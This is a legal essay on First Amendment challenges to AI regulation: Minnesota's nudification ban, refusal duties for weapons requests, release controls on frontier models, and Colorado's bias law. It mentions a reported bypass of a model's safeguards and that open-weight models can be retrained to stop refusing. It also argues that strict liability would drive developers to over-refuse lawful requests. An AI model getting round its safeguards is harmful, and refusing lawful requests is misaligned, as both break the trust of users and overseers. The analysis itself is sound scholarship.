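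HF 1606 covers more than nudity because it borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's law on sexual assault. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, lists "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". That breadth makes sense for assault, since groping a stranger's inner thigh is wrong whether or not it is bare. Applied to pictures, the definition could cover bare legs, and nothing limits "breast" to women. An earlier Senate version, published by the Minnesota Legislature, used the definition in the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, which covers only the genitals, pubic area, anus and a woman's nipple. Many of xAI's examples would have fallen outside that version.

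The duty applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They may not let users nudify images with the service or nudify images for them, and nobody may advertise a service that does either. A general image generator has the same duty as an app sold for undressing people. The law exempts software that requires "technical skill" of the user, so the maker of a traditional photo editor is not liable if someone uses it to make a fake nude by hand. HF 1606 does not punish the user, but a separate bill from May 2026, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114*, would make nudifying another person's image a crime.

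Anyone depicted can sue the company for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can also seek up to $500,000 in civil penalties for "each unlawful access, download, or use". xAI calculates a possible penalty of $50 billion by applying this maximum to 100,000 images and counting each image as one unlawful use. A judge could impose far less, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But 100,000 images is a plausible number. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days after a new editing feature launched on X. That estimate was not limited to Minnesota, and not every sexualised picture would meet the law's definition.

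### xAI's objections

xAI does not dispute that the state may try to stop people spreading fake nude images of others without their consent. Its own policies already forbid users to make them. The company's complaint is about everything else the law covers. It argues that HF 1606 is content-based, because it applies according to what a picture shows, and overbroad, because many of those pictures are lawful. Gizmodo lists some of xAI's examples, which include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and an AI image of the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers.

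The law also has no exception for consent. At a hearing in August, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said that Minnesota "would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves", according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. An online shop might have a similar problem if its app let a customer upload a photo of herself in a winter coat and see how she would look in a bikini.

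xAI's other main objection is that the company is liable even if it did not know about an image and had tried to prevent it. *Smith v. California* (1959) supports this objection. Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in his shop, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because a cautious bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and customers would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. An image generator facing $500,000 per mistake has a similar reason to refuse anything close to the line. The comparison is imperfect, since a bookseller does not write his stock, whereas xAI built the system that makes the pictures and can test it. Dunn suggested that Minnesota could protect companies that act in good faith, and could limit the law to images that people share without consent.

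On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without joining it. It took no position on whether the court should suspend the law, but most of its criticisms matched xAI's. Federal law on intimate images applies only to people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and protects adults only if they did not consent. HF 1606 has none of these limits. The department pointed out that Minnesota's law could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, but federal law would not. It also cited executive orders calling for one national AI standard instead of "50 discordant state ones". Those orders do not override state law, so the comparison with the federal statutes is the more useful part of the filing.

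### Minnesota's defence of the law

Minnesota Attorney General Ellison's office argues that xAI has no speech interest of its own in these pictures. Its trial court brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), notes that xAI's complaint calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and its output "images and videos that users create". In the state's view, supplying a tool to everyone expresses nothing. Other developers have argued that their models' output reflects their own editorial choices, but xAI's description of Grok makes that argument harder for the company to make.

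The state also says that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights, because it suspends people who make fake nudes and has sued some of them. This is persuasive for a user who wants a fake nude of a classmate, but less so for one who wants an image of a shirtless politician, since xAI would like to serve that user. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers defend their customers' right to buy books, partly because the sellers would have to obey the law or risk punishment. xAI is in much the same position.

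Minnesota next argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. The brief cites an appeals court decision that compared software for breaking digital copy locks to lock picks for burgling bookshops. A ban on lock picks does not interfere with reading. But a lock pick works on any bookshop, whatever it sells, whereas nobody can tell whether Grok has broken HF 1606 without looking at the picture. The state replies that its purpose is to prevent abuse, not to suppress an idea, and that the law treats politicians and pop stars alike. That shows the law is viewpoint-neutral, but not that it is content-neutral. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about signs, the Supreme Court held that a law that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny even if its purpose is innocent.

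The overbreadth dispute depends partly on whether to count images or kinds of image. Minnesota counts images, relying on xAI's own figures for 2026, which include about 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests. xAI gave no comparable figures for lawful pictures. It counts kinds of image, such as satire, swimwear and self-portraits, and can easily add more. Courts favour the state's approach, because since *Moody* and *Hansen* a challenger has to show that a law's invalid uses are substantially disproportionate to its valid ones. NetChoice struggled to do this because its members held the evidence. xAI has its own records and could show a court how often users ask for beach pictures and how often its filters refuse them.

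The state also needs to show that the law's central uses are valid. It argues in its brief that obscenity, AI-made sexual images of children and "revenge porn" have no First Amendment protection. This is right about obscenity but too simple about the other two. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld the conviction of a man who had put his young half-sister's face on a pornographic picture of adults and sent it to her. The judges did not treat the picture as ordinary child abuse material, since no child had taken part in a sexual act, but they found that the law he was convicted under survived strict scrutiny. HF 1606 would probably survive a similar analysis when applied to Grok making a fake nude image of a schoolgirl.

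xAI says Minnesota could rely on existing laws, including the state's own law against sexual deepfakes. Ellison's office answers that those laws work only after someone has seen the image, reported it and identified its maker, and it cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The brief compares this approach to putting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. It also argues that the victim suffers an injury as soon as the software makes the image, even if the user never shows it to anyone else. If a court accepts that argument, laws against sharing are not an adequate substitute. If it does not, the state will find it harder to justify a ban that takes effect so early.

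The state's replies about consent and satire are less convincing. It argues in its brief that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one, and that a satirist can use Photoshop. By that reasoning, a state could ban almost any convenient means of expression as long as a slower one remained. The state also overlooks people who cannot use Photoshop well, whom AI tools help most. Ellison's office adds that the law exempts parody because it covers only realistic images. However, under the law's definition, an image is realistic if viewers would believe that the body part is the person's, even if they would not believe the scene. Nobody would believe an image of two governors as sumo wrestlers, but some viewers might assume that the bare chests were theirs.

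A state court could solve some of these problems by reading "intimate part" narrowly. The brief suggests that the federal court ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what the term means if the answer is unclear. A narrow reading would resolve the example of the shirtless politician, but it would be harder for judges to read a consent exception into the law.

### Four rulings that left the speech question open

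On 29 July, xAI asked Judge Donovan Frank to stop the law before it took effect, and he refused two days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) notes that Governor Tim Walz had signed the law nearly three months earlier and that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". Frank set a hearing for 19 August instead.

On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction for the same reason. He wrote that xAI would have sued sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". Outlook Business reports that he thought the constitutional questions needed full examination rather than an early answer. xAI appealed the same day. Miller (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* that within a week Frank had also refused to suspend the law during the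 appeal.

Courts usually treat any loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, but the Eighth Circuit has recently been stricter. The state's brief cites *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), in which the court reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed such harm in a speech case. The Eighth Circuit also counted Mary Franson's 16-month delay against her in the challenge to Minnesota's election deepfake law, saying it undercut the "sense of urgency" that injunction requests normally involve, according to Bloomberg Law. xAI waited less than three months and told the appeals court that it had not delayed.

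The Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction on 2 October while the appeal continues. The state had urged the court not to, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relied on CBS Minnesota. Judges normally consider who is likely to win before granting such an order, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI. But they may have been influenced by the size of the penalties or by doubts about Frank's view of the delay.

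News reports describe the law as on hold, though xAI originally asked Frank only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI. The company sued Ellison, not the people who can claim damages under the law. An order against him does not by itself prevent a woman from suing xAI over a fake picture of her, although xAI could then raise the First Amendment as a defence.

None of these orders decided whether Grok's pictures are speech, whether xAI can assert its users' rights, which level of scrutiny applies or whether the law is overbroad. The state asked Frank on 19 August to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI lacks standing and that the law is constitutional. He put that request on hold on 1 September after both sides asked him to, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Eighth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal itself.

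### What happened to Grok in Minnesota

The law had an effect before any court considered whether it was constitutional. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI had altered Grok in the state by the time Frank ruled in September, and warns that a national service's features could increasingly differ from state to state. xAI had told the court that it could switch off its image-editing feature selectively.

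The state used that fact to argue that compliance was cheap and xAI's losses were only financial, but the same fact also supports the company's free speech claim. According to xAI's complaint, Grok Imagine's editing feature can restore old family photographs and turn pictures into colouring pages, neither of which HF 1606 forbids. If a developer can be sure of avoiding $500,000 penalties only by switching off editing, users lose these lawful uses too. If it can comply with a filter that blocks mainly sexualised edits, users lose much less and the state's argument is stronger. A court would need evidence about how well the filters work, but when the state filed its brief, xAI's file contained only one declaration and a copy of one policy.

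### Punishing the person or regulating the tool

Most laws on fake nude images punish the people who make or share them, not the companies that supply the software (Fortune, 2026). Such laws have a better record in court. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, which an appeals court had struck down as overbroad. Michael Casillas had used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video of her and then shared it.

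In *Casillas*, the court upheld the law because it passed strict scrutiny, not because such images are unprotected speech, as Ellison's brief claims. This makes the decision more useful to the state, since it shows that sexual privacy can justify a content-based law. It also sets a harder test, since the law survived largely because it was narrow. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant shared the image intentionally and knew or should have known that the person depicted had not consented, and that this person reasonably expected privacy. The law also had exceptions, including one for matters of public interest. HF 1606 has none of these features.

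Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. Vermont's supreme court upheld a law against sharing intimate images under strict scrutiny in *State v. VanBuren* (2019). The Illinois Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *People v. Austin* (2019), partly because it saw the law as a privacy rule. All these cases involved real images, and a defendant could argue that a fake reveals no secret. That seems a weak reason to protect a fake, because the victim still has to live with people believing the body is hers, and the picture contributes even less to public knowledge than a real one.

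The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers both real and fake images. It criminalizes knowingly publishing them without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms have to act only after someone has identified a particular image, so they can judge one complaint at a time, although critics warn that the short deadline encourages them to delete lawful pictures without checking.

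A rule that binds the tool applies before anyone knows who will be hurt. It covers anonymous users and users abroad, whom Minnesota could never prosecute, and it can prevent an image that no court could later remove from the internet. But the software usually cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented. A man who shares his former girlfriend's picture knows whether she agreed, while Grok receives only a photograph and a request, and cannot easily determine whether the woman in the picture typed it. This may explain why Minnesota left consent out, since any user could claim to have it.

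Legislators could still write a narrower duty that covers only actual nudity and sexual acts, excuses companies that used reasonable safeguards, and lets adults prove that they are editing their own pictures. Dedicated "undressing" services would have little defence under such a law, because some advertise with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". Texas instead lets people depicted in nudified images seek damages from the owner of the website or app, according to Fortune.

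### The European ban and proportionality

The European Union has banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Unlike HF 1606, the ban targets intimate images of people who have not consented. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and this maximum does not increase with the number of images.

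EU law also protects freedom of expression, in Article 11 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under Article 52, a European court would apply the same test to this ban as to any other restriction on a right, without first asking whether the ban is content-based or the pictures are commercial speech. The law must clearly provide for the restriction, which must leave the essence of the right intact and serve a legitimate aim. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning that it can achieve the aim, goes no further than necessary and does no more harm to expression than the aim justifies. American strict scrutiny also includes a necessity test, but it starts with a strong presumption against the law, whereas proportionality lets judges weigh each side's interests more openly.

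An American court treats the victim's privacy as a government interest that may justify limiting speech, while the EU Charter makes her private life and dignity rights of their own. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated a 14-year-old girl's right to private life because its law gave her no effective remedy against her stepfather, who had hidden a camera to film her naked. That court is not an EU court, but EU judges follow its case law when they interpret matching rights in the Charter. A government in Europe may therefore have a duty to act against intimate images, while the US Constitution generally creates no such duty.

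European courts don't always favour privacy over expression. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held by four votes to three that an Austrian court's ban on a gallery exhibiting a painting was disproportionate. The painting showed politicians and church figures naked in sexual positions, with photographs of their faces stuck onto painted bodies. The Court reasoned that it was obviously satire and no one would take it for a record of real events. A realistic AI image of the same scene would be much harder to defend.

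*Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022) is the closest European precedent for a duty to refuse. Poland challenged an EU rule that in practice made large platforms filter uploads for copyright infringement. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule because it included safeguards for lawful uploads, but said that a filter unable to distinguish properly between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. An AI company could use that reasoning against a regulator who demanded a filter so strict that it blocked holiday photographs. Unless Minnesota could show that software cannot reliably check who is asking, HF 1606 would also be hard to defend under a proportionality test, because refusing to edit a woman's own picture at her request protects nobody.

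## Keeping weapons instructions from the public: refusal rules and release controls

Minnesota's ban on fake nudes protects the person in the picture, whereas a duty to refuse help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons would protect unidentified people from an attack that may never happen. It would also restrict answers on subjects that doctors, scientists and security engineers deal with every day.

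No US law appears to require AI models to refuse requests for weapons instructions. Developers have their models refuse these requests by choice, and SB 53 can hold a large developer to what its own safety framework promises. The law firm Paul, Weiss described federal AI policy in the summer of 2026 as a mix of executive orders and export directives with no overarching rules. The bills that come closest to imposing a refusal duty regulate the developer's precautions rather than the model's answers. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties but let developers decide how to reduce that risk. Arguments about a refusal duty therefore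 have to draw on cases about books, lectures and magazines.

### Manuals, lectures and the hydrogen bomb

The rule against incitement is little help to a state here. In *Brandenburg*, the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction because Ohio had punished him for advocating violence in general, rather than for inciting imminent lawless action. A model can explain how to make a weapon without urging anyone to use it, and its user may take months to act.

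Courts have given less protection to speech that works like a manual. In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following advice in *Hit Man*, a guide to contract killing. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding the murders. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant the book to help criminals. The judges warned that the First Amendment might bar a claim against a publisher that merely foresaw that readers could misuse its information. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

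Congress wrote a similar requirement into 18 U.S.C. 842(p). The statute makes it a crime to teach people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information on the subject, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person knowing that he plans such a crime. Prosecutors used the law against Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who in 2019 explained bomb-making to an undercover agent posing as someone who wanted to attack a Texas politician. A chemistry lecturer who teaches a class the same facts without that intent or knowledge commits no crime. The statute covers biological and chemical weapons but does not mention computer attacks.

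*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows that the government can sometimes win without proving intent. Federal law bans "material support", including training and expert advice, for foreign groups that the government lists as terrorist. American campaigners wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that it was regulating only conduct, because the campaigners' guilt depended on what they said. It still upheld the ban on their teaching by six votes to three, deferring to the judgment of Congress and the executive that even peaceful help could strengthen a violent group. To be guilty, the campaigners needed only to know that the group was linked to terrorism. The Court stressed that people could still speak freely if they did so independently of the group. A chatbot,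 however, answers anyone who types a question and usually cannot tell who that is.

The best-known case about a weapon of mass destruction is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The judge feared that it would help another country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think that readers could build one from it. After a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case without a final ruling, and the magazine ran the article. The case suggests that judges will restrain speech if the possible harm is severe enough, and that a ban achieves little once the facts are available elsewhere.

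Eugene Volokh's 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* questions whether intent is the right test, because two people can publish the same dangerous fact for opposite reasons and a jury can only guess at a writer's reason. Volokh would allow restrictions in roughly three situations: when someone gives the information to a few people, knowing they will probably use it for crime; when the information has almost no lawful use; and when it could cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. The Supreme Court has not adopted these exceptions.

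### Looking for intent in a developer

Suppose a user asks a model about a pathogen over several weeks, never mentions a plan, and later uses the answers in an attack. A prosecutor relying on 842(p) would have to show that somebody intended the crime or knew of this user's plan. The model has no legal personality, so its state of mind does not count. Nobody at the company read the conversation, and company policy prohibited the answers.

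General knowledge that some customers are dangerous is unlikely to be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies whose services the group had used. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided the attack merely by failing to remove the group. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided drug cartels by supplying dealers they knew to be careless. Neither ruling rested on the First Amendment, but both show how hard it is to prove that a company's indifference to its customers' crimes amounts to aiding them.

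Intent is easier to prove against a company that advertises an unrestricted model to criminals. A developer may also know enough to be breaking the law if its safety staff read a user's plan for an attack and leave his account open.

A refusal duty would close this gap by binding the developer whatever it intended. It would also be harder to defend, because the intent requirement keeps 842(p) from reaching textbooks. As a middle course, a legislature might require recklessness, which the Supreme Court held was enough to punish a threat in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). A developer might well be reckless if it released a model after its own tests showed that the model could guide novices through making a weapon, and the evidence would be in the developer's files.

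### Whether code and model weights are speech

A government could avoid arguing about individual answers by regulating the model itself. In the 1990s the United States required an export licence for strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court ruled that its source code, the version people write and read, was speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 and held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent.

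Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from *Bernstein* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the resulting weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is protected, though Mark and Scher say it refused that protection.

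Other courts protected code as speech but also considered what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that a law professor's encryption source code was speech, but that judges must consider its function when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit upheld an order against the magazine under intermediate scrutiny, because the restriction targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

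The gun-file cases are closer to weapons instructions. The company Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told it to take files offline because foreigners could download them, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend that policy, mainly because doing so might harm national security. New Jersey then banned giving such files to anyone in the state who lacks a gun maker's licence. In February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge.

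The Third Circuit rejected the argument that all code is speech. The court held that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" is unprotected, according to the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026). *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a new five-factor test for distinguishing protected code from unprotected code. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint gave too few facts about how people used the files to communicate, so the court did not decide that every gun file is unprotected (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The Supreme Court does not appear to have acted on the company's petition.

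A developer that publishes model weights could learn from that defeat and show that researchers study, alter and write about the weights, but it would still face the obstacle that no one can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly tell a machine what to do. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that a language model is a model of expression and therefore deserves strict scrutiny as "pure speech". Digital recordings give this view some support, because nobody can read a song's file, but banning the file would plainly suppress the song. The comparison is limited, because the file plays one song that a musician chose, whereas weights can produce answers that nobody has composed.

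*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gives developers another argument. Vermont restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, if the purpose was marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. However, people read prescription records to learn something, which is not how they usually use model weights. Vermont had also singled out drug marketers while letting researchers use the same data, and a law restricting the weights of every model above a certain capability would not single out a speaker in this way.

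The government's best precedent on national security is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral, and found that keeping data on 170 million Americans from a foreign adversary justified it under intermediate scrutiny. The Court relied on Congress's prediction of what China might do, without requiring proof that China had already done it. The government could use the same reasoning to defend a rule keeping powerful model weights from hostile states, because the rule would concern who holds the weights, not what the model says. But Congress passed the TikTok law after years of hearings and negotiations, and the Court emphasised that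 its ruling was narrow.

These disputes matter most for open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so a refusal duty that covered altered copies would in practice ban publishing the most capable models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

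### A refusal duty in two sentences

A legislature that wanted a refusal duty might begin with something like this:

> A developer shall ensure that its AI model refuses every request for help in making or using a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. A developer whose model gives such help shall pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each answer.

The state would probably defend the clause first as a rule about conduct. This argument works when the model itself breaks into a hospital's computers, because breaking in is a crime whoever does it. It works less well when the model only writes, because the Supreme Court rejected the same defence in *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Chiles*. Software for attacking a computer falls in between, and under *Corley* a court could uphold a limit on what the program does.

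The state could also argue, as Salib does, that the answers are nobody's speech. If a court agreed, the clause would probably survive as written. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar view but accepts that some laws about AI output could still be unconstitutional.

If the answers are protected speech, the clause is content-based because it singles out a subject, though it does not favour a viewpoint. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling state interest, but the wording is much too broad to survive strict scrutiny. It could cover a nurse asking how to recognise nerve-agent poisoning, or an engineer asking the model to attack her own network to find its weaknesses. The term "chemical weapon" is also vague. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the federal ban on chemical weapons against a woman who spread irritant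 chemicals on her rival's door handles and letterbox, and the Supreme Court refused to read the ban that widely. With a million dollars at stake for each mistake, a developer would block whole fields of chemistry and computer security. Users denied lawful answers could then invoke their right to receive information.

Finally, a state might argue that the answers are crime-facilitating speech that the First Amendment does not protect. No Supreme Court decision recognises such a category, although Justice Stevens noted in *Stewart v. McCoy* (2002) that the Court had never decided how far the First Amendment protects instructions for crime. The clause requires neither intent nor knowledge of a particular plan, so it doesn't fit *Rice* or 842(p). The state's best support would be Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm, which would cover instructions for a biological attack that could kill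 thousands, but not for most computer intrusions. Advice on finding software flaws also has many lawful uses.

A redraft could address most of these objections:

> A developer shall take reasonable precautions to stop its AI model from giving detailed instructions that would substantially help a user make a biological or chemical weapon capable of mass killing, unless the instructions are already easy to find. This duty does not apply to general scientific explanations or to users whose identity and lawful research purpose the developer has checked.

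The redraft drops cyber weapons, which the legislature could deal with separately by banning unauthorised intrusions that a model carries out itself. It protects textbooks and hospital work, and it punishes carelessness instead of every mistake. The exception for easily found material draws on SB 53 and answers the objection from *The Progressive* that a ban on available facts does no good. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could still point to alternatives, such as checking who buys dangerous materials. The state would have to show that they leave a serious gap, and it could not count on the deference that Congress received in *Humanitarian Law Project*. I expect this version to have a reasonable chance even under strict scrutiny, and a good one under anything milder.

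### Permission to release a model

A refusal duty targets particular answers, while a release control can keep a whole model from the public, including its lawful answers. If the model's output is speech, a release control may be a prior restraint. The Supreme Court is most hostile to direct orders not to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Justice Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think an order classifying AI research as secret would have to meet this standard, but courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models.

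Licensing systems can survive free speech challenges if they limit officials' power. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court, and prove its case there, and it required a judge to rule promptly. The Court requires less of content-neutral permit systems, but even these need clear standards. A test of what a model can do to computer networks looks more like a content-neutral permit than like film censorship.

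Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells officials to design a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency identifies these models through classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed a permit system without a statute to support it.

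Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department invoked a statute to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days before. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The administration said that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws it revealed were minor.

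Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. The company promised to give officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on release protocols and that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back.

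### Whether the directive was lawful

A court would probably look first at whether the export rules covered the models at all, since that could make a constitutional ruling unnecessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they did. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, but its letter covered every foreign national. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce might reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. It could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, as Rozenshtein suggests, though that would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking the whole model. In January the House of Representatives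 passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Against a First Amendment challenge, the government would rely on *TikTok* and argue that it was worried about what the models could do, not about any opinion they expressed. But the TikTok law was public, and Congress had set its terms. Anthropic received a letter that set no public standard, took effect immediately and did not require a judge's approval. The letter's ban was also broad enough to cover Canadians who work from Canada as developers for Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. Because Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for every customer, American users with no connection to the government's concern lost access too. The government can answer that it never ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans,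 but their loss of access was a predictable result of the letter.

Legion sued on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). One argument in its complaint is that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions to protect the flow of ideas. The court does not appear to have ruled, and it may have had little left to decide because the controls ended a week after Legion sued.

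### When a voluntary system becomes a licence

OpenAI's next release made the order's word "voluntary" harder to believe. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner, argues that OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, also describes the system as involuntary preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

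*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) suggests how a court might treat such requests. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for cooperating and mentioned that the police had the lists too. Distributors were legally free to ignore the notices, but the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an informal system of censorship. The comparison is strongest if a developer can show that it delayed a model out of fear. It is weaker in that the commission disliked what the books said, whereas the AI order deals with cyber abilities.

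The government finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the public still does not know which models it covers or who may see it. Secrecy makes the system hard to defend under the licensing cases, because a judge cannot tell whether officials followed a standard that nobody outside the system has read. It also makes a lawsuit less likely, since a developer that wants approval for its next model has good reason to cooperate.

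Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test questions classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections even though courts have not decided whether weights are speech. Congress could take the 30-day limit from the June order, add written reasons and fast access to a judge, and confine officials to testing what a model can do. That last limit matters because, as Center for American Progress warns, officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Courts could strike down such a demand more easily than any other part of the system, but the public might never learn about it.

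## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law: a duty to change answers

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered the effects of a model's output on people applying for jobs, loans or homes. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" in May 2024. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the company's side two weeks later. The legislature then replaced the law before it was due to take effect on 30 June, so no judge has decided whether Colorado could make developers correct bias in their models.

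### What SB 24-205 required

The law applied mainly to "high-risk" AI systems, those that make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in one. Consequential decisions affect whether people get education, jobs, loans, health care, housing, insurance, legal help or essential government services, and on what terms. The threshold for a substantial factor was low, because an AI system could meet it by generating "any content" about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision.

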